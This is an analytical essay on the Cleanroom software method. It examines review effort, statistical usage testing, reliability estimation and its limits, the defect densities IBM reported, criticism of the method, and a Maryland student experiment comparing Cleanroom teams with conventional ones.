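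Compiling a program does not run it, so the ban on running code leaves open whether developers may compile. Linger treats the first compilation as a measure of quality, so some teams evidently verified their code before compiling it. One IBM component of 3,500 lines had five syntax errors, and about 60 percent of the programs in a NASA project compiled correctly on the first attempt.

Compiling the code before the review seems better than waiting until afterwards. A compiler finds misspelt names in seconds, and reviewers who have to look for them have less attention left for the logic. Modern compilers also detect many more kinds of mistake than older ones did. Waiting does, however, give the team an early sign of how carefully it has read the code. Cleanroom always allowed developers to run experiments on a computer to compare algorithms, measure speed or learn how somebody else's software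 behaved.

### How long reviews take

In 1993, Linger claimed that most conditions take a few seconds to check. In the 1994 revision, reprinted in the *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, the figure is "a few minutes". Linger gives no measurements for either.

An increment of 10,000 lines with one condition for every four lines has 2,500 conditions. At five seconds each, the team needs about three and a half hours to review them. At three minutes each, it needs 125 hours, or 625 person-hours for a team of five, not counting reading beforehand. Ericsson set aside two days a week for preparing and holding reviews on its operating system project, which suggests that the time per condition is closer to minutes than seconds.

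Advocates also argue that reviews cost no more than the testing and debugging they replace. IBM's tape drive team compared the two on a single module. Unit testing took one and a half person-weeks and found seven faults. A review took an hour and a half and found the same seven, plus three more. (Linger's article in the same publication puts the testing at ten person-days.)

The hour and a half is the length of the meeting. If all five members attended, the review took seven and a half hours of work, so the saving is about eight to one rather than forty to one, and less once preparation is included. That is still a good result for the review, but it comes from one module that the team selected, and neither account gives the order of the two methods. If testing came first, the reviewers may already have known about seven of the ten faults.

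Ericsson reported that finding a fault took less than one person-hour in reviews and 17.5 in testing. This comparison is unfair to testing, because good reviews leave fewer faults for testers to find, while much of the testing time stays the same. If testers spend 1,750 hours and find 100 faults, each fault takes 17.5 hours. If the reviewers had left 1,000 faults for the same tests to find, each would have taken less than two hours.

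Figures for whole projects avoid this problem because they include the time spent in reviews. Redwing's developers produced 486 lines per person-month, 36 percent more than forecast. However, the forecast was the project's own estimate, and the product grew from an expected 72,000 lines to 107,000. Lines per month are also a questionable measure of success here, because the method encourages people to write less code.

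The evidence makes it plausible that a trained team has time to verify everything, but it does not show that the work is quick. Beginners will probably be slower. The Army engineers found team reviews slow and awkward at first, though they came to regard them as one of the best parts of Cleanroom.

### When a review becomes a formality

Redwing's incomplete intended functions are a documented example of how reviews can go wrong. The other problems described here, and their signs, are inferences from how the procedure works.

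An intended function written after the code may repeat the code's faults, as "charge becomes 0 if total is over 50, otherwise 4" would. One sign of this is that the intended function follows the code step by step, with the same tests in the same order. Another is that the intended functions always appear after the code in the version history.

An intended function, such as "work out the delivery charge", can also be so vague that any code satisfies it. A reviewer can test for this by imagining a deliberate fault, such as charging £4 on large orders and nothing on small ones. If the intended function doesn't rule out the fault, the team has nothing to verify the code against.

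In a walkthrough, the author takes the team through the code with an example, such as an order of £80, and everyone agrees that the result is right. This helps explain the program, but it checks only one case. If reviewers can remember the examples but cannot explain why the code is right for every order, they have not verified it.

Deference is harder to see. On Redwing the author led the discussion, with the team leader and usually a Cleanroom expert in the room. A junior programmer might hesitate to disagree with all three, and the unanimity rule may add to the pressure, because one objection holds up everybody. Linger's case for the rule assumes that each member verifies each condition individually. If four people just agree with the fifth, only one person has checked the condition. It is a bad sign if the same person always answers first, or if nobody can remember a junior member stopping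 a review. Asking everyone to write down an answer before anyone speaks would probably help.

When a review finds no faults, the author may have removed them all beforehand, or the reviewers may have missed some. The faults that testers find later are better evidence of how well the review worked. Mills expected reviewers to miss mostly simple blunders. Consistent with this, Linger reports that only five of the 63 errors in a prototype that IBM built for air traffic control required a change to the design. If testers keep sending back faults that require a redesign, the reviewers have probably been agreeing to conditions without checking them.

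## Measuring the result with statistical usage testing

Because the developers never run their code, statistical usage testing is Cleanroom's only measurement of whether the verification reviews worked. The test cases have to be a random sample of expected use so that the tester can estimate how often users will see a failure. For example, two failures in 50 randomly sampled cases give an estimate of about one failure in 25 runs. If the tester picked the 50 cases by hand, the results would describe only those cases. Mills and colleagues argue that statistics apply even though a program always does the same thing with the same data, because its users don't always do the same thing.

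### Drawing test cases from a usage profile

A *usage profile* lists what users can do with a program and how likely they are to do each thing. Linger gives a small example with four actions, and divides the numbers from 00 to 99 among them in proportion:

| Action | Share of use | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Update | 32% | 00–31 |
| Delete | 14% | 32–45 |
| Query | 46% | 46–91 |
| Print | 8% | 92–99 |

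To create a test with six actions, the tester draws six random numbers. In Linger's first test, the numbers 29, 11, 47, 52, 26 and 94 select update, update, query, query, update and print. In the second, 62, 08, 39, 78, 82 and 65 select query, update, delete and three more queries. A computer can produce thousands of these tests.

A real user's next action depends on what they have just done. Someone who has just looked up a record is more likely to update it than someone who has just signed on. Testers can represent this with a *Markov chain*, a set of situations with the probability that each will come next, given the current one. After a query, for example, the chain might give a 50 percent chance of another query, 40 percent of an update and 10 percent of signing off.

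The probabilities in the usage profile come from prospective users or from records of earlier versions, and the profile has to include users' mistakes. Giving every input the same probability would not work. Mills gives the example of a compiler, which accepts only a tiny fraction of all possible texts. It would reject almost every random text, so most of its code would never run.

The testers work out the correct result of each test from the specification, while the developers are still writing the code. Then they run the tests, compare the results, and record how long the program ran between failures, in hours, processor time or number of transactions. Because each increment runs together with the earlier ones, the oldest code gets the most testing. Mills gives the number of corrections for the flight software of a US Air Force helicopter:

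| Code | Tests of increment 1 | Tests of increments 1–2 | Tests of increments 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increment 1 | 27 | 1 | 2 |
| Increment 2 | | 20 | 5 |
| Increment 3 | | | 21 |

Each increment needed at least 20 corrections when the testers first ran it and few afterwards, so later increments had a fairly stable base.

### Estimating reliability while the program changes

The usual measure is the *mean time to failure* (MTTF), the average time a program runs before it fails. If nobody is changing the program, the testers can average the times they observe. But Cleanroom developers correct the program after a failure, and each corrected version has its own reliability. If they correct it after every failure, the testers see each version fail only once, which gives them very little information about that version's MTTF.

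The model that Currit, Dyer and Mills (1986), in *Certifying the reliability of software*, derived for this purpose combines the evidence from all the versions:

MTTF = M × R^c

- **M** is the mean time to failure when testing begins, before any corrections.
- **R** is the factor by which each correction multiplies the mean time to failure.
- **c** is the number of corrections so far.

Suppose M is 10 hours, R is 1.2 and the developers have made 15 corrections. Since 1.2^15 is about 15.4, the estimated MTTF is about 154 hours. At this rate the estimate doubles roughly every four corrections. If R is below 1, the corrections are making the program worse.

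The testers estimate M and R from the results. Taking logarithms turns the formula into a straight line, log MTTF = log M + c × log R, which they can fit to the times they have observed. The estimates can vary widely when there are few failures. *Engineering Software under Statistical Quality Control* (Cobb and Mills, 1990) gives an example from a real project in which the successive values for R were 0.59, 1.36 and 3.60. Between the last two estimates, the predicted MTTF rose about fiftyfold, largely because one version ran 35 times as long as the one before it.

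Mills and colleagues call the model "a contractual basis" for certification. They compare certifying software to certifying a bank's net worth, where someone establishes the facts and then does a prescribed calculation. No measure of reliability is best for every purpose, but if the developer and the customer agree on a formula before testing starts, neither can switch to a more convenient one afterwards.

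The model assumes that every correction is equally effective, which need not be true. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reprint data from an experiment that removed faults from a program one by one. The probability of failure fell by factors of about 9, 41, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.5 between successive versions. Butler and Finelli fitted a model of the same form to these data, with a constant factor of about 4. For the last version, the fitted model predicts one failure in about 3,800 inputs, but the experiment measured one in about 1,300. A certificate based on the fitted model would have overstated the program's reliability about threefold.

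Corrections can also introduce new faults. Mills, citing the IBM researcher E. N. Adams, says that at least 15 percent of fixes made while debugging do so. By 1993 Mills had adopted a stricter rule, under which any failure invalidates the certification. After the correction, the testers start again without using their earlier results. This takes much more testing, but the result no longer depends on an assumption about R.

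### What a run of passes is worth

Suppose a program fails on 1 percent of runs. It passes one random test with probability 0.99, and n tests in a row with probability 0.99^n. For 299 tests, this is just under 0.05. If a program passes 299 random tests without a failure, then either it fails on less than 1 percent of runs or an event with less than a 5 percent chance has happened. Statisticians describe this as 99 percent reliability per run at 95 percent confidence.

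If a program passes all n tests, the 95 percent upper confidence bound p on its failure probability satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. This bound is about 3/n, so showing 99.9 percent reliability takes about 3,000 passes.

A four-person IBM team wrote 600 lines of system software that passed 130 statistical tests without a failure. Linger's table of results lists it at zero errors per thousand lines. By the formula, its failure probability was below about 2.3 percent per run, at 95 percent confidence, so the tests could not rule out a program that fails once in every 45 runs.

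Readers can easily infer more from such figures than the tests support. Cobb and Mills list a research project "certified to 0.9978 with 989 test cases", during which the testers found 36 failures. Even if all 989 test cases had passed, they would have supported a reliability of only about 0.997 at 95 percent confidence. The 0.9978 is evidently a best estimate, which a customer could easily mistake for a lower limit.

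Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similarly modest conclusion with a different argument. They consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a program and sees it run for some time without failing. For this observer, the program has a 50 percent chance of running for the same time again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 9,000 is 10 percent.

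All these calculations require that the tests match real use, that the testers notice every wrong result, and that nobody has changed the program since the run of passes began.

### Why counting faults is misleading

Suppose one order in 2,000 at the online shop comes to exactly £50, so the delivery program with "more than" instead of "or more" fails at that rate. A test of 299 random orders has only about a one in seven chance of including such an order. Even the simplest blunder can therefore be hard to find by testing if it rarely causes a failure, although Mills expected testing to find simple blunders easily.

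Adams studied how often individual faults caused failures in nine of IBM's most widely used products. Cobb and Mills give the averages in eight classes, here combined into four:

| Average time for one user to meet the fault | Share of faults | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,600 or 5,000 years | 61.6% | 2.9% |
| About 160 or 500 years | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| About 16 or 50 years | 7.7% | 31.0% |
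| About 19 months or 5 years | 1.4% | 53.7% |

So many customers were running the same product that IBM could learn about a fault that a single user would meet once every 5,000 years. The pattern was nearly the same in all nine products. Mills and colleagues conclude that a company could remove more than 60 percent of the faults and still reduce the failure rate by less than 3 percent.

Defect density is a poor measure of reliability. A program with ten faults that each cause a failure every 5,000 years fails about once in 500 years. A program of the same size with a single fault that causes a failure every 19 months has a tenth of the defect density but fails about 300 times as often. The densities that IBM reported for Cleanroom projects may reflect how carefully the teams worked, but a customer cannot tell from them how often the software will fail.

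Mills also used Adams's data to argue against *coverage testing*, in which testers try to run every part of a program. If coverage testing is equally likely to find any fault, most of the faults it finds will rarely cause failures. Usage testing tends to find the faults that cause the most failures. Mills calculated that correcting the next fault found by usage testing would increase the MTTF about 30 times as much as correcting the next one found by coverage testing. Cobb and Mills had calculated 21, but they left out a division, and including it also gives 30.

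Cobb and Mills go on to call usage testing 20 times more cost-effective, but this doesn't follow, because their calculation compares the value of corrections and leaves out the cost of finding the faults. It also relies on data from products already on sale, and code that has just been through a verification review might have a different mix of faults.

### When people use the program differently

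A reliability figure applies to a program under a particular pattern of use. If the shop starts selling a £50 gift box, and one order in 20 now comes to exactly £50, the faulty delivery program fails 100 times as often as before, with the same code. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system was much more reliable at some sites than at others. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

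Mills responds by defining the profile for a class of users, since no single user will match it exactly. A company with several kinds of customer could certify the program separately for each. Testers who keep separate results for updates, deletes and queries can also recalculate the overall figure when the proportions change. Recalculating would not have helped the shop, because the change there was within a single kind of action.

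The problem is probably manageable when a program replaces an older one and the company has records of how people used it. Littlewood and Strigini mention industrial projects where predictions from testing proved accurate in later operation. For a new kind of product, the profile is largely a guess, and Cobb and Mills sensibly recommend continuing to measure reliability after release.

### Rare failures with serious consequences

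The code for the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor might run once in several years. Tests drawn from a profile of ordinary use would almost never run it, and a high MTTF for the whole system would not show whether the shutdown code works. Linger proposes certifying such functions separately, with their own profiles. Mills would divide the tests into hundreds or thousands of groups according to likelihood and importance. Some groups would contain a single critical case that the testers always run.

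A separate usage profile for emergencies can produce a useful reliability figure. Suppose a plant needs an emergency shutdown once in 10,000 hours on average, and the shutdown software passes 299 tests drawn at random from realistic emergencies. We can then be 95 percent confident that the software fails in less than 1 percent of emergencies, or less than once per million hours on average. Showing this by running the whole plant would take about three million hours.

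This works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. Cases that testers choose by hand can also reveal faults, but they cannot contribute to the reliability estimate. Mean time to failure counts all failures equally, whether the program prints a date in the wrong format or destroys a database. A contract based on it should specify separate limits for serious failures.

### Reliability too high to test

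Some software has to be far more reliable than any of these examples. Littlewood and Strigini cite the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. This is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to test for reliability this high. A system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight has an MTTF of about ten billion hours. Observing a single failure would take more than a million years on average, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

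Correcting faults along the way does not solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini report figures from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated MTTF, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each remaining fault takes longer to find and matters less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated their fitted line for the program in the fault-removal experiment to the reliability required for flight. The developers would have had to remove 23 faults, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years.

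Systems that rarely have to respond can be exceptions. If a system has to respond only once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's formula gives an expected testing time of 16 days. An emergency shutdown system might qualify if a computer can simulate the emergencies quickly, but a flight control system does not because it responds ten or more times a second.

Computers have also become much faster. In their retrospective *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that simulation now allows far more testing, and deny that they ever set a fixed numerical limit. They argue that doubt remains about other things, such as the *test oracle*, the means of deciding whether a result is right. If the oracle contains the same misunderstanding as the program, a billion passed tests will not reveal it. Claims of extreme safety remain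 unreliable in practice, and Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the expensive analyses behind them as "so often wrong".

A Cleanroom team does not rely on testing alone, because it also reviews an argument that the program is correct. Littlewood and Strigini doubted in 1993 that a good development method could make up for the limits of testing. If a method has produced the required reliability in all ten of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, they would put the chance of success on the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92 percent. If a proof turns out to be wrong, the program's failure rate could be almost anything.

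In the retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini say that a correctness argument is poor evidence that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, but can be evidence that it has no faults at all. A sound argument could distinguish a perfect program from one that fails every 10,000 years, which testing cannot do. The argument's value then depends on how often accepted arguments turn out to be wrong, and Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects those figures, even for formal proofs.

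## The defect densities IBM reported and what they count

Cleanroom projects recorded how many faults testers found in code that had already passed a verification review. This was the one record they kept of how often accepted arguments were wrong. Each fault meant that a whole team had either agreed to a bad argument or checked the code against an intended function that was wrong or incomplete. Linger published a collection of these figures in 1993, and they became the main evidence for the method.

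### Faults that the reviews missed

All the projects in this table are IBM's except Martin Marietta's. "About" marks fault counts calculated from the density because Linger doesn't give the counts themselves.

| Project | Thousands of lines | Faults found in testing | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwing | 107 | 274 | 2.6 |
| COBOL Structuring Facility | 52 (new code) | 179 | 3.4 |
| Device controller, two increments | 40 | about 72 | 1.8 |
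| Helicopter flight software | 33 | 79 | 2.3 |
| Language product, first increment | 21.9 | about 46 | 2.1 |
| Air traffic control prototype | 17.8 | 63 | 3.5 |
| Database transaction processor, first increment | 8.5 | about 15 | 1.8 |
| Graphics layout editor, first increment | 6.7 | about 34 | 5.1 |
| Local network software, first increment | 4.8 | about 4 | 0.8 |
| Image compression component | 3.5 | 3 | 0.9 |
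| Martin Marietta documentation system | 1.82 | 0 | 0 |
| System software, first increment | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

Linger's average is 3.3 faults per thousand lines, while the projects in the table average about 2.6. Linger's average gives larger projects more weight, and it includes three NASA projects that account for about half of all the faults and have higher densities than most projects in the table. The figures are not exact. For example, 79 corrections in 33,000 lines is 2.4 per thousand, not 2.3, and Mills's breakdown of the corrections to the same flight software adds up to 76.

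The developers corrected these faults before delivery, so the densities do not describe the software customers received. *Cleanroom*, a set of lecture slides from James Madison University, seems to present a testing density as a delivered one. It lists "< 3.5 / KLOC delivered" for the method, which is about the level that Linger reports for testing.

Figures for delivered software are much scarcer. Customers reported seven minor errors in the COBOL product in its first three years, or about 0.1 per thousand lines. In the *Cleanroom Pamphlet*, Linger writes that a device controller, apparently the one in the table, had no errors in two years at more than 300 customer sites. Redwing's testers had expected customers to find 0.5 errors per thousand lines, or more than 50 in total. Three trial sites found none, and later customers had found none by the time of a 1994 article, when the product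 had been on sale for at most a year.

Mills and colleagues put ordinary software at one to ten errors per thousand lines after delivery, and good software at less than one. The Cleanroom products did very well by that standard. But the number of errors customers report also depends on how many customers use the product and how heavily. The controller's record is the most impressive because 300 sites used it. Linger does not say how many customers the COBOL product had.

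### When the counting starts and stops

Cleanroom projects count every fault found from the first execution onward, while conventional projects often leave out those found in unit testing. Linger estimates that, with this omission, a project with 25 or more errors per thousand lines could report only five.

It also matters when the counting stops. Hausler gives Redwing's figures by stage:

| Stage | Thousands of lines | Faults | Per thousand lines |
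|---|---|---|---|
| Testing of increment 1 | 16 | 43 | 2.7 |
| Testing of increment 2 | 50 | 41 | 0.8 |
| Testing of increment 3 | 41 | 97 | 2.4 |
| System testing of the whole product | 107 | 93 | 0.9 |
| Total | 107 | 274 | 2.6 |

A third of the faults appeared only in system testing, which included performance tests and the three trial sites. Five of the projects in Linger's table had finished only a first increment, so their figures probably leave out faults that appear only in system testing. One increment's density is also a poor guide to the next, since Redwing's second increment had about a third the density of its other two.

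The database project is another example. In 1993 Linger reported 1.8 faults per thousand lines for a first increment of 8,500 lines. A year later, Hausler, Linger and Trammell reported 2.4 for a first increment of 21,500 lines. If the 21,500 lines include the earlier 8,500, the added code had about 2.8 faults per thousand lines.

### Which lines count

The COBOL product had 85,000 lines, but Linger divides its 179 corrections by only the 52,000 new lines. This is the fair choice, and it makes the result look worse, at 3.4 corrections per thousand lines instead of 2.1.

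The device controller's 40,000 lines of C included 30,500 lines of "function definitions". Linger does not explain the term, but it probably refers to the intended functions that Cleanroom programmers write beside their code. Function definitions in the usual C sense contain nearly all of a program's working code, so there would be little reason to count them separately. If the term does mean intended functions, the controller had only 9,500 lines of code, and its defect density was about 7.6 per thousand lines instead of 1.8. The 1994 figures for what seems to be the same controller are 1.2 per thousand over 86,000 lines, of which 64,000 were function definitions. Without those, the density is about 4.7.

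The choice of which lines of code to count can even create a trend. The US Army's Picatinny Arsenal used Cleanroom to rebuild the computer that soldiers use to aim mortars, and its engineers reported their results in the *Cleanroom Pamphlet*. They divided the failures found in testing each increment by all the code written so far. The last column shows the same failures divided by the new code only.

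| Increment | Failures | New lines | Total lines | Reported density | Density in new code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 8,500 | 8,500 | 2.82 | 2.82 |
| 2 | 9 | 13,563 | 22,063 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 | 6,516 | 28,579 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 6 | 9,576 | 38,155 | 0.16 | 0.63 |

The reported defect densities fell until the third increment, but densities measured against new code fell only until the second. Both sets of densities are low. Much of the drop after the first increment had little to do with programming. In 19 of the first 24 failures, the developers had made an approved change to the design and nobody had updated the testers' specification. Successive increments had 2, 3, 3 and 6 coding errors, and the rate rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 per thousand new lines. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, and some of the later failures may have come from older code.

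### How hard the testers looked

A defect density includes only the faults that somebody found. Statistical usage testing tends to miss faults that rarely cause failures, and most of the faults in Adams's data were of this kind. A programmer doing unit tests looks for faults of any kind. If two teams wrote identical code, a team that did only statistical usage testing might well report a lower density than one that also did unit tests.

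Linger does not give the amount of testing for most of the projects. The tape drive team ran 490 random tests on the final version of its software and found no errors. The formula for a run of passes puts the failure rate below about 0.6 percent per test at 95 percent confidence. This is a good result, but it gives little information about how many rarely triggered faults remained.

### What the averages combine

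Linger labels several of the projects "partial Cleanroom", including the database, network and air traffic control ones, and counts them in the average. Redwing used statistical testing on only about 40 percent of its code. Combining these projects with full Cleanroom projects makes it harder to tell which practices produced the results.

By 1994 the average had fallen from 3.3 to 2.3 faults per thousand lines, over 17 projects and nearly a million lines. Almost all of the fall came from adding one project, not from teams getting better. That project, Ericsson's operating system, had 350,000 lines and about one fault per thousand. Without it, the average would have been about 3.2. The published accounts of the project also disagree about its staffing and duration. Hausler, Linger and Trammell describe 73 people working for 33 months, while Linger's article of the same year gives 70 people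 and 18 months.

Nearly all of these figures come from people who promoted or taught the method. Linger's Cleanroom centre at IBM trained and advised other teams, and Hausler was a manager there. Hausler's presentations had also helped persuade Redwing's managers to adopt Cleanroom. Mills was affiliated with Software Engineering Technology, a company that sold Cleanroom training and employed one of the Army report's authors. This is normal for a new method, since its inventors are usually the first to use it, and these people were open about their jobs. But they could choose which projects to report, and Linger does not say whether any Cleanroom project failed or gave up the method.

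The most important omission is the number of faults that each project's reviews caught. Without it, nobody can calculate what share the reviewers missed. Three faults per thousand lines would be an excellent result if the code had sixty before review, but a poor one if it had six. Mills and colleagues say that more than 90 percent of all defects in their three projects were found before the first execution, but they don't give the counts or separate what reviewers found from what programmers found alone in their own code.

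### The comparison with ordinary code

Linger compares the average of 3.3 errors per thousand lines with a range of 30 to 50, which he describes as typical of ordinary code entering unit testing. Ordinary code would then have at least nine times as many errors per line as Cleanroom code. Linger gives no source for the range. The 1994 articles lower it to "25 to 35 or more" and cite a book by Dyer.

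Another estimate can be derived from figures in a 1987 article by Mills and colleagues. They put the industry average at 50 to 60 errors per thousand lines over all of development, and say that ordinary projects find about 60 percent of these before first execution, which leaves 20 to 24. They also say that Cleanroom cut the total by as much as half, to 25 to 30 per thousand, and that less than 10 percent of these remained at first execution, which is at most 2.5 to 3. On these figures, Cleanroom code had about one-eighth as many errors when first run. Making fewer errors accounts for a factor of two, and finding more of them before execution accounts for a factor of four.

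The agreement with Linger's results is encouraging, but the same small group supplied both sets of numbers, so it is not independent confirmation. None of the IBM projects had a matched control, meaning a similar team that built the same product in the ordinary way. The Army engineers compared their project with five earlier ones at the same centre, but only on productivity. They had no reliable record of faults in the older software.

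Even with an accurate baseline, the comparison would be between code a team had spent days reviewing and code its author had just finished, so some difference is inevitable. A manager deciding whether to adopt Cleanroom would want to know what the team could have achieved by spending the same hours on ordinary inspections and unit tests, and Linger's figures don't measure that.

The true advantage could therefore be much smaller than ninefold. It is less likely to be zero, because the gap is so large and the few figures from customers are also good.

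### Zero faults in a small program

The two projects with no faults are less impressive than they look. Suppose a team's code contains an average of d faults per thousand lines, scattered independently. The chance that a program of n thousand lines contains none is then e^(−dn), which falls to 5 percent when d is about 3/n. Finding no faults therefore rules out only densities above about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence.

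For the 600 lines of system software, the upper limit is 3/0.6, or 5 faults per thousand lines. A team with that rate would average three faults in programs of that size, but about one program in twenty would have none. For Martin Marietta's 1,820 lines, the limit is about 1.6 per thousand. The image component's three faults in 3,500 lines are compatible with a rate of about 0.2 to 2.5 per thousand.

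So the system software project may have been no better than the Cleanroom average, or even somewhat worse. Finding no faults is still evidence that the program had a lower density than Linger gives for ordinary code. At 30 faults per thousand lines, it would have contained 18 on average, and the chance of none would be about one in 65 million. All this assumes that the tests found every fault, and 130 tests may not have. Real faults also tend to cluster, which makes a program with none more likely than the formula gives.

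### One product built in two ways

The best evidence from inside IBM is an early project in which programmers verified part of the product and debugged the rest in the usual way. According to Mills and colleagues, the verified part provided about half of the product's functions but had a quarter of the errors and less than 10 percent of the severe failures. Errors in the verified part also took about a fifth as long to correct.

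If the two parts were about the same size, the verified code had a third as many errors per line as the debugged code and less than a ninth as many severe failures. This comparison is better than one with an industry average because both parts belonged to the same product and presumably went through the same system tests.

Mills and colleagues do not name the project, give its size or the number of errors, or say why some parts were verified and others debugged. If the managers gave the verified part to their best programmers, or chose the simplest functions for it, that could explain much of the difference. The verified half of the functions may also have contained less than half the code. But if the errors in the debugged part were counted only after its programmers had finished their private debugging, the comparison understates how much better the verified part did.

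A threefold reduction is more believable than a tenfold one, though still large for a change in working methods. The evidence for it is one unnamed project, which the method's inventors described in a few sentences.

### What the COBOL team did in its reviews

Sources disagree about whether the team that built the COBOL product used the method. Mills and colleagues write that the team verified every control structure in the design in a "formal, mathematics-based group inspection". In a NASA report, *The Cleanroom Case Study in the Software Engineering Laboratory*, Green, Kouchakdjian and colleagues (1990) write that the same project's developers, hired straight from college, wrote simple designs and small procedures, "with walkthroughs used as a substitute for verification".

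If NASA's version is right, the 3.4 faults per thousand lines are evidence for simple code and careful group reading, not for checking correctness conditions one by one.

Mills and his colleagues were closer to the events, since one of them, Linger, had managed the project, but they also had more reason to describe it as a model of the method. The NASA authors were writing second-hand, but they had advice from Dyer and another IBM employee, and had no obvious reason to play down the verification. They add that the emphasis was on proving the design correct instead of finding errors, which is not how people usually describe a walkthrough. Perhaps both accounts describe the same spoken reviews, and NASA reserved the word "verification" for something more formal. The team may also have become less strict as the product grew from the 40,000 lines described in the 1987 article to the 80,000 in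 the NASA report. Neither account includes records of the reviews, so it is unclear how strictly IBM's best-known Cleanroom team followed the correctness conditions.

### Beizer's criticism

Boris Beizer, who wrote widely used books on software testing, thought Cleanroom's good publicity was undeserved. In *Cleanroom process model*, an article in *IEEE Software*, Beizer (1997) complained that almost nobody had published criticism of it. Beizer agreed with much of what Cleanroom teams did, but not with their rejection of every kind of testing except random usage testing, and thought the attack on unit testing had encouraged "dangerous malpractice". According to a University of Washington lecture slide, Beizer asked whether the comparisons with other methods were fair, why teams should give up unit testing, and why anyone should trust reliability models so much when realistic usage profiles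 are hard to obtain.

Cleanroom's advocates had already answered some of this. To make the comparison fair, Linger insisted on counting defects from the first execution for both kinds of project. This removes one bias, but the comparison still lacks controls and the baseline is still in doubt. On coverage, Johnnie Henderson, a consultant at the contractor Loral, cites a study by Dyer in the *Cleanroom Pamphlet* in which statistical tests covered all of the high-level requirements, 90 percent of those for subcomponents, and about 80 percent of all requirements. The tests therefore never exercised about a fifth of the requirements, though Henderson presents the result as reassuring.

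Beizer's objection to the ban on unit testing is the strongest of the three. To justify a ban, advocates would have to show that teams do better with reviews alone than with both reviews and unit tests. IBM's figures don't show this, because they compare verification with ordinary debugging. The review of the tape drive module found every fault that unit testing had found and three more, which suggests that unit tests add little after a good review, but that was only one module. A team that gives up unit testing and then reviews carelessly has lost its main protection, which may be the malpractice Beizer had in mind.

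Beizer also said that Cleanroom had not entered the mainstream after more than 20 years, while formal inspections, structured programming and testing with coverage tools had. Cleanroom was about 15 years old by then, but the contrast was fair.

### Why the method did not spread

Henderson had tried to explain the slow adoption two years earlier. Many people thought the method too mathematical and too radical for real projects. It banned unit testing, which most programmers did, and most software organisations were not disciplined enough to follow a strict process at every stage. Henderson was still hopeful, and quoted an estimate that a basic innovation typically takes 30 years to transform an industry.

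The Army project is evidence against the first and third of these explanations. Picatinny had no defined process and low morale when the project began, and managers worried that the method would be too mathematical. Its engineers learned the method through training and regular visits from expert coaches. They liked it and planned to extend it to the rest of the centre. The coaching took 10 staff-months over the first four increments and the training took 6, compared with 86 for the work itself. The US defence department was paying for this demonstration, but the expense may have put off organisations without a sponsor.

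Sommerville, who wrote a standard textbook on software engineering, says in *Cleanroom experience* (2008) that there was considerable interest in Cleanroom in the late 1990s but that there had been no recent reports of its use. He accepts that it worked for skilled and committed engineers in technologically advanced organisations. Whether it could work elsewhere was unknown, because most of the reports of success came from its developers. *State of the Machine*, published in the programming magazine *Dr. Dobb's* and written by someone who had used Cleanroom, credits Mills and Linger's earlier work on structured programming with changing the industry, but admits that their later work on box structures "did not enjoy such a large reception".

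Cleanroom also lost its base at IBM. The company sold its federal systems business, where the method began, to Loral in 1994, and Linger moved to the software institute at Carnegie Mellon. Other companies could take up incremental development and team reviews without the rest of the method. Programmers were harder to persuade about the ban on unit testing, because they had to give up a familiar habit before seeing any benefit. On Redwing, most of the sceptics changed their minds only when the testers found so few errors in the first increment.

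## What the Maryland experiment and the NASA projects found

An experiment with students at the University of Maryland compared teams that only reviewed their code with teams that also tested it, a comparison missing from IBM's figures. NASA then tried the method on ground software for satellites. Researchers outside Mills's group led both studies, so the results are more independent than IBM's. However, two IBM employees, Michael Dyer and Terry Baker, lectured to the NASA team, and Baker was also one of the Maryland experimenters.

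### Fifteen student teams

Selby and colleagues gave the same six-week project to two software design classes. Ten teams used Cleanroom in autumn 1982, and five control teams used a more conventional approach in autumn 1983. The students had an average of 1.6 years of professional experience. Each team had to write an electronic mail system that could send messages, reply to them and keep mailing lists. The finished programs had between 800 and 2,300 lines.

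Everyone wrote in Simpl-T, a language new to the students, so no one started with an advantage. This also made the ban on running code easier to enforce, because students could easily have found a compiler for a common language elsewhere. The Cleanroom teams could check their syntax by computer, but otherwise relied on reading, walkthroughs and inspections. The control teams could also run and debug their programs, and estimated that they spent 39 percent of their checking time on reviews and 61 percent on tests.

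Both groups also had an independent tester. Each team planned a series of releases, usually four. Selby ran random tests on each release and told the team which tests had passed. The usage profile came from eleven experienced users of a university mail system. At the end, Selby ran 50 random user sessions on each team's final release. The researchers also scored 16 required functions as working fully, partly or not at all.

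In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed, and in the same direction, if the method had no effect. The last column leaves out a control team that had only one member.

| Measure | Cleanroom average | Control average | p | p without the one-person team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 0.088 | 0.197 |
| Sessions passed, ignoring repeats of a failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 0.055 | 0.128 |
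| Sessions passed, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 0.134 | 0.285 |
| Releases delivered | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Hours connected to the computer | 41.0 | 71.3 | 0.089 | 0.012 |

Six of the ten Cleanroom teams delivered at least 91 percent of the required functions. On average, about 11 of the 50 final sessions failed on a Cleanroom system and about 20 on a control system, counting repeated failures. All ten Cleanroom teams made every delivery they had planned. Two of the five control teams did too, and the other three together made five of their twelve planned deliveries.

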